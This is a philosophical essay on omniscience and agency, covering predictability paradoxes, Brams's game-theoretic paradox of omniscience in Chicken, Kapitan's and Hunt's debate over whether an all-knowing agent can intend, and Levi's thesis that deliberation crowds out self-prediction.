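So Mises has it nearly backwards. Foreknowledge is most depressing for an agent that can't do anything about what it foresees, and an omnipotent agent doesn't have that problem.

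### The stone

A better-known argument against omnipotence doesn't involve knowledge. Could an all-powerful agent make a stone too heavy for it to lift? If it could, there would be something it couldn't lift, and if it couldn't, there would be something it couldn't make.

The answer depends on what omnipotence is:

- **If the agent is essentially all-powerful**, it can't make the stone. A stone too heavy for an agent that can't fail to lift stones is a contradiction.
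- **If the agent is contingently all-powerful**, it can make the stone. It would then stop being all-powerful, but until it makes the stone there is nothing it can't lift.
- **If omnipotence includes contradictions**, as Descartes thought, the agent can make the stone and then lift it anyway. This is absurd, but someone who asks for one contradiction can't complain about getting two.

The same replies apply to Mises's question about whether an all-powerful being can make something "immune to his later interference". Mises overlooks the difference between having a power and having used it. For example, a king who can abdicate is still king until he does.

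Foreknowledge also gives the agent a substitute for immunity. Suppose it wants to be sure that a lake will stay wild forever. A limited agent might fence the lake and throw away the key, in case it changed its mind. An all-knowing agent that knows it will never touch the lake doesn't need to guard against this, even though it still has the power to interfere.

### A lamp that defies predictions

An all-powerful agent could presumably build a lamp that reads a prediction of its own behavior and does the opposite. The lamp stays off if someone shows it a card marked "on" and lights up if the card is marked "off". Nobody can show this lamp a correct prediction, even though a child who saw the card could say what the lamp would do.

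A correct prediction would have to be a fixed point, meaning a prediction that the lamp's response matches. The lamp has no fixed point, because it turns off if the prediction is "on" and on if the prediction is "off". But some devices that react to predictions can still be predicted correctly. Suppose a dimmer reads a predicted brightness of *x* per cent and sets its brightness to 100 − *x*. A prediction of 20 or 90 would be wrong, but a prediction of 50 would be right, because 100 − 50 = 50.

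*Does deliberation limit prediction?*, a blog post, describes a human version of the lamp. Researchers have a machine that is 99% accurate at predicting what Bob will do when he hasn't seen the prediction. Bob is a rebel, and if he does see it, he does something else. The post identifies three assumptions that can't all be true:

- Some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
- Some process, when it receives a prediction of its own behaviour, always behaves differently.
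- Someone successfully runs the two together.

Which one to give up depends on the case. Most people who think about time travel conclude that a traveller can't kill his own grandfather, so they reject the possibility of rebellion. But it is hard to see what would stop Bob from rebelling. The post suggests that we might have to accept that nobody can always predict Bob accurately, even with full information about him. It adds that this may not be very troubling when the prediction affects what he does.

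The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that hiding the prediction wouldn't help. If a rebel has the same information as the predictor and can do the same calculations, he can work out the prediction himself and then defy it. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied a year later that the predictor and the rebel can't both have enough time. The predictor has to work out what the rebel will do, including any calculation the rebel makes, while the rebel has to finish working out the prediction before he acts.

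*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers, 2010) distinguishes between predictors inside and outside the universe. If the universe is deterministic, an observer outside it could in principle predict everything that happens in it. A predictor inside the universe can't always do this, because its prediction is one of the causes of what happens next. So determinism doesn't guarantee that anyone inside the universe can foresee what everyone else will do.

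An all-knowing agent can know what the lamp will do without being able to announce it correctly to the lamp. When the agent holds up the card with "on" written on it, it knows that the card is wrong and the lamp will stay off, so it isn't ignorant of anything. Neither the agent nor anyone else can show the lamp a correct card, because there isn't one. This inability doesn't count against the agent's power any more than its inability to make a square circle.

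A lamp wired to the agent's beliefs would be a more serious problem. Suppose the lamp lights up exactly when the agent believes it won't. If the agent has a belief about whether the lamp will light up, that belief is false, and if it has none, there is a truth it doesn't know. So this lamp and an all-knowing agent can't both exist. An essentially all-knowing agent therefore can't make the lamp, although here too it is only failing to do something contradictory.

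This isn't entirely satisfying, because such a lamp looks easy to make. If the agent's beliefs were states of a brain or a computer, somebody could attach a sensor and a switch to them. An all-knowing agent therefore seems to need either beliefs that no device can read in time, or enough power to protect its omniscience by stopping anyone from building the lamp.

### Two machines that predict each other

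The physicist David Wolpert proved a result about predictors inside the universe in *Physical limits of inference* (2008). He considers all possible histories of a universe and the devices that exist within them. Each device can be set up in various ways, which amounts to asking it different questions, and it answers yes or no. The proof doesn't depend on how fast the devices are, how much memory they have, or what the laws of physics are.

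Suppose there are two devices, A and B, and each can correctly answer yes-or-no questions about what the other will answer. Suppose also that their set-ups are independent, so that any question to A can occur together with any question to B. Then we can ask both of these at once:

- We ask A, "Will B answer yes?" If A is right, A and B give the same answer.
- We ask B, "Will A answer no?" If B is right, A and B give different answers.

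At least one of the two devices must be wrong, so two independent devices can't each reliably predict the other. Even a single device can't correctly answer the question "Will you answer no?", because either answer would be false.

The independence assumption is essential, because the contradiction would never arise if something about the universe always prevented us from asking A and B those two questions together. The result is also about the answers that devices give, and an agent can know things that it doesn't put into its answer. For example, if someone asks an all-knowing agent "Will you answer no?" and insists on a yes or a no, the agent knows which answer it will give and knows that answer will be wrong.

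(A formal agent that tries to *prove* what its own output will be runs into related trouble.)

### Losing at Chicken by knowing too much

Foreknowledge can put an agent at a disadvantage even when there is no paradox about it. The political scientist Steven Brams studied games between people and a godlike opponent in *Superior Beings*, which first appeared in 1983 (Brams (2007), in *Superior Beings*, is the second edition). One of them is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each would like the other to swerve. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the agent's rank first:

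| | Opponent swerves | Opponent drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Agent drives on** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the agent is all-knowing but has only ordinary power, and the opponent knows this. If the opponent swerves, the agent will foresee it and drive on, since 4 is better than 3, and the opponent will get 2. If the opponent drives on, the agent will foresee that and swerve, since 2 is better than 1, and the opponent will get 4. So the opponent drives on, and the agent has to swerve.

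In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, the fourth chapter of his book, Brams counts 78 different games in which two players each have two options and neither ranks any two outcomes equally. In six of them, including Chicken, the opponent can get his best outcome at the agent's expense because he knows the agent is all-knowing. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience. In two more, both players would prefer another outcome to the one they get, but they can't reach it if the opponent knows the agent is all-knowing.

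We can also ask how good the agent's foresight has to be before it becomes a handicap. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, study players who predict their opponents correctly with probability *p*. If we apply their method to Chicken and treat the ranks as amounts of value, the opponent can expect:

- from driving on: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
- from swerving: 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*

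The opponent does better by driving on whenever *p* is above ½. But a crash is usually much worse than the other outcomes. If it is worth −20 to the opponent instead of 1, driving on is worth 24*p* − 20, which is more than 3 − *p* only if *p* is above 0.92. The opponent therefore does better to swerve against a fairly good predictor, because it might wrongly expect him to swerve and drive into him. An all-knowing agent never makes that mistake, so the opponent can drive on, relying on it to swerve.

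Known foresight doesn't always hurt. Brams and Kilgour identify eight games in which sufficiently accurate predictions lead both players to an outcome that each ranks best or second best, although it would not be stable otherwise. In one of these games, the ranks are as follows, again with the agent's first:

| | Opponent chooses top | Opponent chooses bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses left** | 4, 3 | 2, 4 |
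| **Agent chooses right** | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |

The agent will answer top with left and bottom with right, so the opponent has to choose between 3 and 1. The opponent chooses top, which gives the agent its best outcome. Without the predictions, the players would have no stable pair of choices, because one of them would always want to switch.

### Does omnipotence help?

Brams himself avoids the paradox by letting the players take turns changing their choices after the game has begun. Suppose both drivers start by swerving, which gives each of them 3. If the agent switched to driving on, the opponent could do the same, and the agent would then have to choose between a crash and giving way. It foresees that it would end up with 2, so it stays at 3, and the opponent reasons likewise. But a driver who has already crashed can't usually go back and swerve. In *Game theory and omniscience* (2023), Jordan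 denies that the paradox can be resolved in normal games and adds that omniscience isn't the only divine property that can be a strategic liability.

Brams also gives his superior being a kind of omnipotence, but it is much weaker than the power to bring about anything logically possible. One form of it is moving power, the ability to keep changing one's choice after the other player has to stop. Open's *Playing with God*, a review of the book, quotes his statement that the being's omniscience and omnipotence "are not absolute".

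An all-powerful agent can change the terms of Chicken. It could turn the opponent's steering wheel. Even if it wants to leave the opponent's choice alone, it can make its own car indestructible, so that a crash is no longer its worst outcome. Suppose a crash is now worth 2.5 to the agent and still only 1 to the opponent. The agent then does better by driving on whatever the opponent does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if he swerves, and 2.5 rather than 2 if he drives on. The opponent can work this out, so he swerves. The agent still foresees his choice, but he can no longer exploit its foresight.

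This remedy fails if the agent wants to avoid the crash for the opponent's sake. The agent could protect him too, but then he would have no reason to swerve. That doesn't matter if the agent only wants nobody to get hurt. But if it wants him to *decide* to give way because he has thought about the danger to others, removing the danger removes his reason to do so.

Sometimes the agent's power is the problem, as with the villagers and their cracked dam. Making the agent stronger won't get them to repair the dam. The agent could make them believe that it won't help, but that would be deception unless it is prepared to leave the dam broken.

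## Can an agent intend what it already knows it will do?

An agent that foresees a game of Chicken still has to drive its own car. Mises thought that an agent with foreknowledge couldn't do even that. In a passage that Callahan quotes for the Mises Institute, he says that a man who knew the future "would not have to choose and would not act." He would be like an automaton that reacts to stimuli and has no will of its own. (The perfect agent here is all-knowing, and its knowledge includes its own future actions. It may or may not be all-powerful.)

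Callahan posed a dilemma in his textbook: if I know what is coming and can't change it, there is no point in trying, and if I can change it, it wasn't certain. Gordon objected that this ignores cases where I know how I will act. He is sure that he will have toast for breakfast tomorrow, and this doesn't stop him from eating it.

In his objection, Gordon separates two things that a person can know. He knows that the sun will rise whatever he does, so he has no reason to do anything about it. He also knows that he will have toast, but only because he is going to make some, and he won't have any if he stays in bed.

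Callahan replies that if Gordon were certain of having toast *come what may*, he would end up eating it whatever he did, and would have no choice to make. But Gordon didn't claim that. Callahan also doubts that Gordon is certain at all. Tonight Gordon might read a convincing study showing that toast is a deadly poison, or tomorrow he might learn that a million dollars is waiting at a lawyer's office if he hurries. His toaster might break, or a terrorist might blow up his kitchen. Callahan concludes that Gordon is only very confident, whereas Callahan and Mises use "certain" to mean inevitable.

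These are good reasons to think that nobody quite knows what they will have for breakfast, but not that someone who did know would be unable to eat it. An all-knowing agent would know whether it was going to read the study and whether the toaster was going to work. If "certain" means inevitable, foreknowledge doesn't make anything certain, because something can be sure to happen even if it doesn't have to. Mises needs an argument about the agent's state of mind to show that an all-knowing agent can't act.

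### Deliberating, deciding and intending

Hunt distinguishes three principles that might provide one:

- Nobody can *deliberate* about what they already know is going to happen.
- Nobody can *decide* on what they already know is going to happen.
- Nobody can *intentionally do*, or refrain from doing, what they already know is going to happen.

"Already" means before the person deliberates, decides or intends. The person must also have the knowledge in mind at the time, since people can deliberate about a question after forgetting that they settled it.

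Many philosophers accept the principle about deliberation. It hardly restricts human beings, because we wouldn't deliberate anyway about the things we know will happen, such as the sun rising. An all-knowing agent that could neither deliberate nor decide might still have intentions. But if it can't intend anything, it may not be able to act either. Hunt thinks that an agent probably acts only when it does something intentionally, although philosophers disagree about this. If he is right, a lake might appear where an agent without intentions preferred one, but the agent would not have made it for a purpose.

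Philip Quinn raised a well-known challenge to the principle about decisions. In his example, Smith knows that if White invites him to tomorrow's concert, he will decide to go. Smith then learns that White will invite him, and infers that he will decide to go. So he seems to know his decision before he makes it.

Kapitan (1984), in *Can God Make up His Mind?*, answers that Smith has probably decided already. Smith intended to go if invited, and when he learned about the invitation he drew the obvious conclusion. Tomorrow he will only *rehearse* his decision, like a man who decides at night to go swimming at nine and thinks of it again on waking. Kapitan also discusses a man who hates winter sports but is engaged to a keen skier. The man knows his values will come to resemble hers, so he knows that next winter he will decide to go skiing. Kapitan suggests that the man may already intend to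 ski, since he is so eager to please her, or may not really know that he will change. But Kapitan admits some doubt that it is impossible to know a decision in advance.

At the end of the article, he extends the problem from decisions to intentions. We don't intend to breathe or blink, because these things happen anyway. Why would anyone bother to intend something they knew would happen?

### Kapitan's argument

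Kapitan (1991), in *Agency and Omniscience*, developed this question into an argument that no all-knowing being could be an agent. Following Hunt's reconstruction, it runs:

1. **Acquisition.** An agent acts only if, at some time, it acquires an intention to do something.
2. **Openness.** An agent acquires an intention to do something only if it sees doing it as an open alternative.
3. **Ignorance.** An agent sees doing something as an open alternative only if it doesn't know whether it will do it.
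4. So every agent is ignorant of something.
5. An all-knowing being is ignorant of nothing, so it is not an agent.

Kapitan supports the acquisition premise by comparing intentions with innate propensities, such as the tendency to blink. Both incline us to behave in certain ways. He thinks an intention differs only in that the agent must have acquired it at some point.

For the openness premise, he relies on what Kapitan calls a principle of "least effort". People don't go to the trouble of intending something unless they presume three things:

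- **Efficacy:** the effort has some chance of success. If I believe that my umbrella is welded to the umbrella stand, I won't form an intention to take it.
- **Need:** the thing won't happen without the effort. If I have a servant who always follows me with the umbrella when it rains, I needn't intend to take it either.
- **Contingency:** it isn't yet settled whether I will make the effort and get the result.

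Hunt, who gave the umbrella example, doubts that the presumption of need always holds. He imagines that a Dr X is about to throw a switch that will control his brain and make him give generously to Amnesty International. Hunt could still form his own intention to give, because he values taking part in a good cause. His intention would be part of what he wanted, as the moves are part of winning at chess. But most intentions aren't like this. For example, nobody would form an intention to get toast if it were coming anyway.

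Contingency matters more. Kapitan gives the example of Nathan, who has ruled out drinking whiskey, perhaps for deep moral reasons. Nathan thinks that he would drink it if he tried, and that he won't drink it unless he intends to. But because his mind is made up, drinking it is no longer an open alternative for him.

Hunt compares Nathan with someone whose phobia of umbrellas is so crippling that she believes she *can't* pick one up. Nathan believes only that he *won't* drink the whiskey, and he could reconsider, just as someone with scruples about borrowing umbrellas might reconsider them in heavy rain. So an option can be "open" because it is within the agent's power, or because the agent hasn't yet settled whether to take it. Drinking the whiskey is open to Nathan only in the first sense.

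According to Kapitan, an action is contingent for an agent if what the agent believes implies neither that the agent will do it nor that the agent won't. An all-knowing agent believes every truth, including that it will make a lake on Tuesday. So making the lake isn't contingent for this agent, and neither is any other action.

### Must an intention have a beginning?

The acquisition premise is easy to overlook because human intentions all seem to begin at some time. But Hunt thinks that if having a beginning were all that distinguished intentions from innate propensities, believers would have no reason to care whether God has intentions. They could trust in God's propensities, which would be just like intentions except that God had always had them.

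In any case, having a beginning doesn't make a propensity an intention. Someone who obeys a hypnotist's suggestion to take an umbrella has acquired the propensity to take it, but she doesn't take it intentionally, because the propensity isn't connected to her beliefs about the weather and her wish to stay dry. Hunt concludes that intentions differ from other propensities in how they depend on what the agent believes and wants.

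Alston argues in *Divine and Human Action* that this kind of dependence doesn't have to take time, although people first want something, then see how to get it, and then intend to do it. He uses functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever does a certain job. A loudspeaker is anything that turns electronic signals into sound, whatever it is made of. Similarly, wanting a lake partly means being in a state that, combined with the knowledge that digging will produce a lake, makes one tend to dig. An intention is the state that leads from such tendencies to the action.

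None of these states has to come before the others. Alston points out that in some physical systems the value of one quantity depends on the value of another at the same moment. For example, the height of one end of a rigid seesaw depends on the height of the other end. Likewise, an agent could intend to make a lake because it prefers one, even if it never had the preference without the intention. If it had preferred the desert, it would have intended to leave the desert alone.

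Alston thinks of God as outside time, and he admits that this makes his concept of God's mind very thin. A timeless agent has no intentions for the future, only what Alston calls executive intentions, which lead directly to the action. It never holds on to a purpose while circumstances change or reaches a decision after deliberating. Alston adds that an all-knowing agent *within* time couldn't form intentions either, because at every earlier moment it would already know what it was going to do. He thinks religious people need a richer picture of God as responding to events, but have to take it as metaphor or symbol.

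Alston's account is also circular, as he admits, because it explains intentional actions by the states that lead to them, and explains those states by the actions they lead to. So we can't learn from it what it is like for such an agent to want a lake. But to act for an end, the agent only has to make the lake because it prefers the lake and knows how to get it, and Alston's account allows for this.

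*The Compatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action* (Hunt 1996) quotes and discusses the main points of Kapitan's 1994 reply to Hunt. One is that intending settles the mind, and that a mind can't be settled unless it was unsettled before. Hunt says this confuses intending with deciding. In his example, he decided two hours ago to phone his mother this evening. He still intends to, but he isn't settling anything now. A mind can also be settled without having become settled, just as a window can be closed without ever having been open.

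Kapitan also argues that acting requires *specific* intentions. Someone might be born with an intention to help the needy, but to act on it, they must intend to help that person over there, now. This requires information about the person, which Kapitan thinks one can get only through causal contact, so specific intentions must be acquired.

Hunt replies that "acquire" can mean either coming to have something one lacked or having something because of something else. Gold acquires its malleability from its atomic structure, but it was never gold without being malleable. An all-knowing agent's knowledge of the needy person could depend on that person in the same way, even if the agent has always had that knowledge. Kapitan's premise requires the first meaning, but his argument supports only the second.

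Quinn suggested that God might have made all his decisions at the first moment of time, so that there was no earlier time when he didn't know what he would decide. Kapitan replied in a 1984 article that anyone who decides something must see the matter as undecided, either before or at the moment of deciding. With no earlier time, God would have to see it as undecided at the first moment itself. Since he has no false beliefs, the matter would then be both decided and undecided. This objection doesn't apply to an agent that has its intentions from the first moment without ever deciding on them.

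So the acquisition premise is poorly supported, and without it the argument fails for an agent that has had its intentions for as long as its knowledge. But suppose an ordinary agent becomes all-knowing on Monday and learns that on Tuesday it will make a lake, which it had never thought of doing. It now has the knowledge without the intention, and if the other two premises are true, it can't form the intention later. Whether this agent can ever intend to make the lake depends on whether knowing what one will do rules out the alternatives.

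### Which beliefs close an option?

Hunt gives the example of having just decided to fail a student but not yet filled in the forms. He believes that he will fail the student, that he will do it only if he decides to, and that he could still change his mind. These beliefs are consistent, because a belief about what will happen needn't conflict with a belief about what could happen.

Kapitan's test produces a conflict because it counts everything the agent believes. If the agent believes "I will make the lake", its beliefs trivially imply that it will. But every statement implies itself, so this alone doesn't close an option. Kapitan argues that his test lets determinists deliberate, since they believe that something determines their choice but don't know which choice it is. Hunt answers that a test counting only beliefs about the past would also let them deliberate. Nobody can change the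 past, so an agent that saw its action following from past events might reasonably feel that it had no choice. Its belief that it will make the lake isn't about the past, so it doesn't count.

Kapitan objected that this distorts practical thinking, since people consider what they expect to happen when they make plans. Hunt replied that an agent can use all its expectations in planning, and that the only question is which of those expectations make an option seem closed.

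Kapitan has a point, because some beliefs about the future do close options. Suppose an agent of ordinary strength knows that lightning will destroy a bridge at noon, and that nothing in the past determines where the lightning will strike. The agent would be foolish to regard crossing the bridge at one o'clock as an open option. Hunt's test still counts the crossing as open, because the lightning is in the future.

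A better test is to count the agent's beliefs about things that don't depend on what it chooses. The lightning will strike whatever the agent does, but the lake will be there only if the agent makes it. The three tests give these results:

| Beliefs that count | "Lightning will destroy the bridge at noon" | "I will make the lake" |
|---|---|---|
| All of the agent's beliefs | Crossing later is closed | Leaving the desert is closed |
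| Beliefs about the past | Crossing later is open | Leaving the desert is open |
| Beliefs about what doesn't depend on the choice | Crossing later is closed | Leaving the desert is open |

The last test is Gordon's distinction between the sunrise and the toast. It also explains why the presumptions of efficacy and need are compatible with foreknowledge. An agent that knows it will make the lake can still believe that there would be no lake if it didn't intend to make one.

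In his 1994 reply, Kapitan offered a new argument against counting only beliefs about the past. The past includes the agent's foreknowledge. If the agent knew last week that it would make the lake, its making the lake follows from a fact about the past.

Hunt considers this an improvement but thinks it needs repair. Some facts that seem to be about the past depend on what happens later. For example, whether someone drank schnapps on 1 May 1994 *for the last time* depends on whether they drink it again, and whether the agent's opinion last week was knowledge depends on whether there is a lake on Tuesday. Kapitan should therefore say that the agent *believed* last week that it would make the lake. That looks like a settled fact about the past, and it guarantees the lake if the agent is infallible.

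This repaired version relies on the same considerations as Pike's argument that foreknowledge rules out freedom, and the same reply is available. If the agent's past belief depends on its choice, the belief doesn't rule out any options. If someone rejects that reply, their argument applies to every choice an infallible being foresees, including the choices of ordinary people, and not specifically to intending what one already knows one will do.

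### The book of life

An agent can also close an option by settling the matter, as Nathan has. This leads to what Hunt considers the best case for the ignorance premise. On Monday, our newly all-knowing agent knows that it will make the lake, and that it won't do so unless it intends to. So it can infer that it will intend to make the lake. If it doesn't intend to yet, it must believe that it will *come to* intend to. Kapitan's defenders have to say that nobody can believe they will come to intend something they don't yet intend.

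Those who think an agent can't deliberate about what it already knows it will decide can appeal to what people say while deliberating. Someone who is still deliberating will say she doesn't know what she will decide, because she hasn't made up her mind. Hunt answers that this explains why she doesn't know, but doesn't show that someone with another source of information couldn't know.

Hunt takes his example of such a source from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A man finds a book of predictions about his life. They keep coming true, so he becomes completely confident in it. Then he reads the last prediction, which is that he will kill himself in five years. He believes it, but his life is going well, and he has no intention of dying. If he ever forms that intention, it will be because his circumstances have changed for the worse. So he can believe that he will intentionally do something without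 intending to do it yet.

It would be natural for this man to rebel, so a reliable book could contain only predictions that come true even though he has read them. Suppose a less dramatic entry reads, "Tomorrow you will lend your neighbour a ladder." Your neighbour hasn't asked for one. The next day she knocks and says her cat is on the roof, and you lend her the ladder because of the cat. You already knew from the book that you would lend it, but the prediction gave you no reason to lend it or to refuse.

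Kapitan could say, as he said about Smith and the concert, that you already intended to lend your things to neighbours who needed them. Perhaps you did, but a general willingness to help isn't an intention to lend this ladder tomorrow, and you learned about the loan by reading it in a book, not by inferring it from your good nature.

So the ignorance premise seems to be false. The agent that became all-knowing on Monday can form an intention on Tuesday even though it already knows that it will.

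It is less clear why an all-knowing agent would wait until Tuesday. The man with the book has no reason *now* to do what he will do later, and you didn't know about the cat. But an all-knowing agent does know about the cat, and on Monday it already has every reason it will have on Tuesday. If its ranking is stable, it has nothing to wait for, so it would naturally intend the lake as soon as it knows about the lake. Knowing and intending will therefore normally go together for this agent, and we can ask which depends on the other.

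### Knowing because one intends

People normally know what they are about to do because they intend to do it. Callahan suggests that Gordon expects to have toast because he always has it on Tuesdays. Gordon's wife might predict his breakfast that way, but Gordon knows he will have toast because he intends to.

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe imagines a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. Suppose the man picks up margarine. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record, but if "butter" is on the man's own list, the mistake is in what the man did. In section 48, Anscombe calls an agent's knowledge of its own intentional actions *practical* knowledge, which is "the cause of what it understands". Ordinary knowledge, which she calls speculative, comes from the things known.

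She took the phrase from Aquinas, who thought that God's knowledge is like this. In the *Summa Theologiae* (first part, question 14, article 8), he compares God's knowledge of created things to a craftsman's knowledge of what he makes. A table comes from the carpenter's idea of it, so he doesn't discover it by looking. Aquinas adds that knowledge produces things only when a will is joined to it. The carpenter, for example, also knows how to make tables that he will never make.

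If the all-knowing agent's knowledge of its own actions is practical, it knows that there will be a lake because it intends to make one. Hunt's third principle is about what an agent knows *before* it intends, so it doesn't apply to knowledge that depends on the intention. The intention doesn't have to come earlier than the knowledge, because the knowledge can depend on an intention held at the same time, or outside time, as in Alston's account.

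Kapitan accepts part of this. He says that the man who decided to go swimming at nine knows what he will do because he has already decided to do it. So Kapitan does not object to an agent that knows what it intends. His objection has to be that the agent must have lacked the intention earlier, and to show that he needs the acquisition premise.

Kapitan's premise about ignorance is the most important, though. If only the acquisition premise were false, foreknowledge would still paralyse any agent that gained it late, whereas if the ignorance premise is false, knowing and intending don't conflict for any agent. Practical knowledge also explains why the ignorance premise seems true. People normally learn what they will do by deciding, so they don't know beforehand. Kapitan treats this ignorance as a requirement for deciding, but it is a result of being undecided, and the man with the book of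 life shows that people can decide without it.

An all-knowing agent can't have only practical knowledge. If its power is ordinary, its intention to dig a canal doesn't guarantee that the banks will hold. It also has to know about the soil, and that knowledge comes from the soil itself, not from the intention. An all-powerful agent doesn't need this information to know that it will succeed. But if nobody can cause another person's free decision, even an all-powerful agent can't learn what other people will freely do by consulting its own intentions.

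This limits how an agent can use its foreknowledge, a problem Hunt leaves open at the end of his 1992 article. Suppose the agent foresees that the people of the desert will say yes when it asks them about the lake. Its reason for asking can't be that it foresees their answer, since they will give that answer only because it asks. To decide whether to ask, it needs to know what they would say if it asked. Theologians call knowledge of what every free person would do in every situation "middle knowledge", and they disagree about whether it is possible.

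Kapitan later defended a narrower claim about foreknowledge in *Tough choices still* (Kapitan, 2015). It concerns choices between mutually exclusive actions when the agent doesn't know that any one of them is the uniquely reasonable choice. He argues that someone facing such a choice must believe that each action is possible for all they know, which rules out knowing what they will do. The choice between equally good lakes in the eastern and western valleys is an example. The agent's reasons favour making a lake but don't settle which one, so it can't infer from them that it will make the eastern lake.

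It can still know this by intending to make the eastern lake. If choosing means going from not knowing which lake it will make to knowing, an agent that has always been all-knowing never chooses between them. But it can intend to make the eastern lake, and make it because a lake is better than a desert.

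## Can an agent deliberate while predicting its own choice?

An agent can intend to make a lake that it already knows it will make, despite Kapitan's argument. It is harder to see how it could *deliberate* about the lake, since people don't normally weigh up a question when they already have the answer. (The perfect agent here is again one that knows everything, including its own future choices.)

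The philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan for this difficulty is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes two versions:

- **Weak thesis:** an agent that is choosing doesn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1.
- **Strong thesis:** an agent that is choosing doesn't give its options any probabilities at all.

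An *option credence* is the probability an agent assigns to choosing an option it is still considering. Both theses apply only to the person choosing. A waiter can think that a diner is 70% likely to order red wine, and Levi allows that the diner could think so herself the day before. On the strong thesis, she can't think so while she is deciding.

An all-knowing agent gives the lake a probability of 1 and the desert a probability of 0. If the weak thesis is true, it therefore can't deliberate about this choice or any other. The strong thesis would have the same result, because it doesn't allow a deliberating agent any credences about its options, including 0 and 1.

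### Betting on your own choice

Philosophers often measure credences by bets. If you would be equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a bet that pays $200 if it rains, your credence in rain is 90/200, or 0.45. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that this method fails for acts you are choosing between, because your willingness to bet that you will perform an act depends on how much you would gain, not on the odds.

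Suppose a diner values red wine at 10 and white at 9. Someone offers her a bet that costs 0.5 and pays 2 if she orders white. She now has four options:

- Refuse the bet and order red: 10.
- Refuse the bet and order white: 9.
- Buy the bet and order red: 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.
- Buy the bet and order white: 9 − 0.5 + 2 = 10.5.

She buys the bet and orders white. The bet breaks even at a probability of 0.5/2, or 25%, so if her betting measured her credence, she must have thought she was at least 25% likely to order white. But she may have been almost sure she would order red, and bought the bet because it made white the better choice.

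Other bets on white confirm that the odds don't matter:

| Cost | Payout | Break-even probability | White with the bet | Does she buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 10.5 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 25% | 9.6 | No |
| 8 | 9.5 | 84% | 10.5 | Yes |

She values the red by 1 more than the white, so she buys a bet on white if it gains her more than 1. Spohn concluded that she has no betting rate for white, and so no credence either.

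Rabinowicz objects that this reasoning seems to assume she is certain to order white once she has bought the bet. She might order red anyway, out of habit. If she orders white with probability *q*, buying the bet is worth 10.5*q* + 9.5(1 − *q*) = 9.5 + *q*, which is more than 10 only if *q* is above ½. And if she were certain that she always chooses what is best, she could usually work out what she would choose, which the weak thesis rules out.

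He then repairs the argument by requiring only that the offer make her more likely to order white. Her response to the offer then can't measure how likely she was to order white before it. Rabinowicz accepts this, but he concludes only that bets don't always measure credences, not that she has none. Similarly, a warm thermometer heats a drop of water, but the drop had a temperature beforehand.

Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would not affect her motives. She agrees on a price for a bet on white with no idea whether she will have to buy or sell it. Suppose the bet pays 2 and her credence in white is 0.1, so it is worth 0.2 to her. At a price of 0.5, she would expect to lose 0.3 if she bought. At a price of 0.1, she would expect to lose 0.1 if she sold. If she wants to rule out an expected loss, she will agree only to 0.2, which reveals her credence. Rabinowicz admits that people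 are rarely this uncertain about what a deal will require of them, and that the rule she follows is controversial.

### Levi's argument and his correction

Levi's own argument uses a bet on the option the diner prefers. Suppose the bet pays 2 if she orders red. If she buys it for 2 and orders red, she gets 10 − 2 + 2 = 10, as much as from the red alone. So she should be willing to pay up to 2 for the bet, and her betting rate for red is 2/2, or 1. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will order red. By the weak thesis, red is then her only option, and the advice to choose the better wine doesn't rule anything out. Levi thinks a theory of rational choice must sometimes rule out something the agent could choose, so he rejects the assumption that she has credences about her own choice.

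Rabinowicz replies that someone who is willing to buy the bet and order red need not be willing to buy the bet whatever she orders. Similarly, a driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that no such doubt can arise, because buying the bet and ordering red is a single option under her control.

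In the same article, Levi corrects Rabinowicz's account of his position. Rabinowicz had written that, for Spohn and Levi, an agent can't have betting rates for its options "on pain of contradiction or incoherence". Levi says that neither he nor Spohn holds this without further assumptions. On his view, an agent could assign credences to its options while deliberating, but they would be a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that has no effect on the deliberation. The agent shouldn't, however, use the same numbers as both credences and fair betting rates. Levi says he always meant his argument to assume that credences and betting rates coincide, but admits he hadn't said so explicitly.

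He also words the weak thesis differently, so that each option must be a *serious possibility*, one that the agent's full beliefs don't rule out. A serious possibility can have a probability of 0. For example, a fair coin tossed forever might not land heads half the time in the long run, although the probability of this is 0. The change doesn't help an all-knowing agent, because its beliefs rule out the desert altogether.

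Levi's argument fits an all-knowing and perfectly rational agent up to a point, since the agent ranks the lake first and is certain that it will choose the lake. But Hájek points out in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that a diner who is certain she will order red can still order white. He adds that the principles of rational choice can still apply to her, by confirming that she is doing the right thing. Likewise, the agent can leave the desert as it is, and it rejects that option because the lake is better. So Levi hasn't shown that the agent's certainty makes rational choice empty.

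### What use is a prediction to someone who is choosing?

Spohn gave a simpler argument that doesn't involve bets. He said that people choose the act they like most, "be its probability as it may", so there is no point in giving them probabilities for their own acts.

The philosopher James Joyce, who replied to Levi in 2002, agrees that option credences can't justify a choice. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes him calling it a fallacy to reason that one should do something because one is likely to do it. But he thinks we need option credences to explain how a decision comes about. As the diner notices the merits of the red, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain, she has decided. Ordinarily, a belief that grew this way would be wishful thinking. Joyce thinks it is legitimate here because beliefs about one's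 own decisions are self-fulfilling and so create the evidence that supports them.

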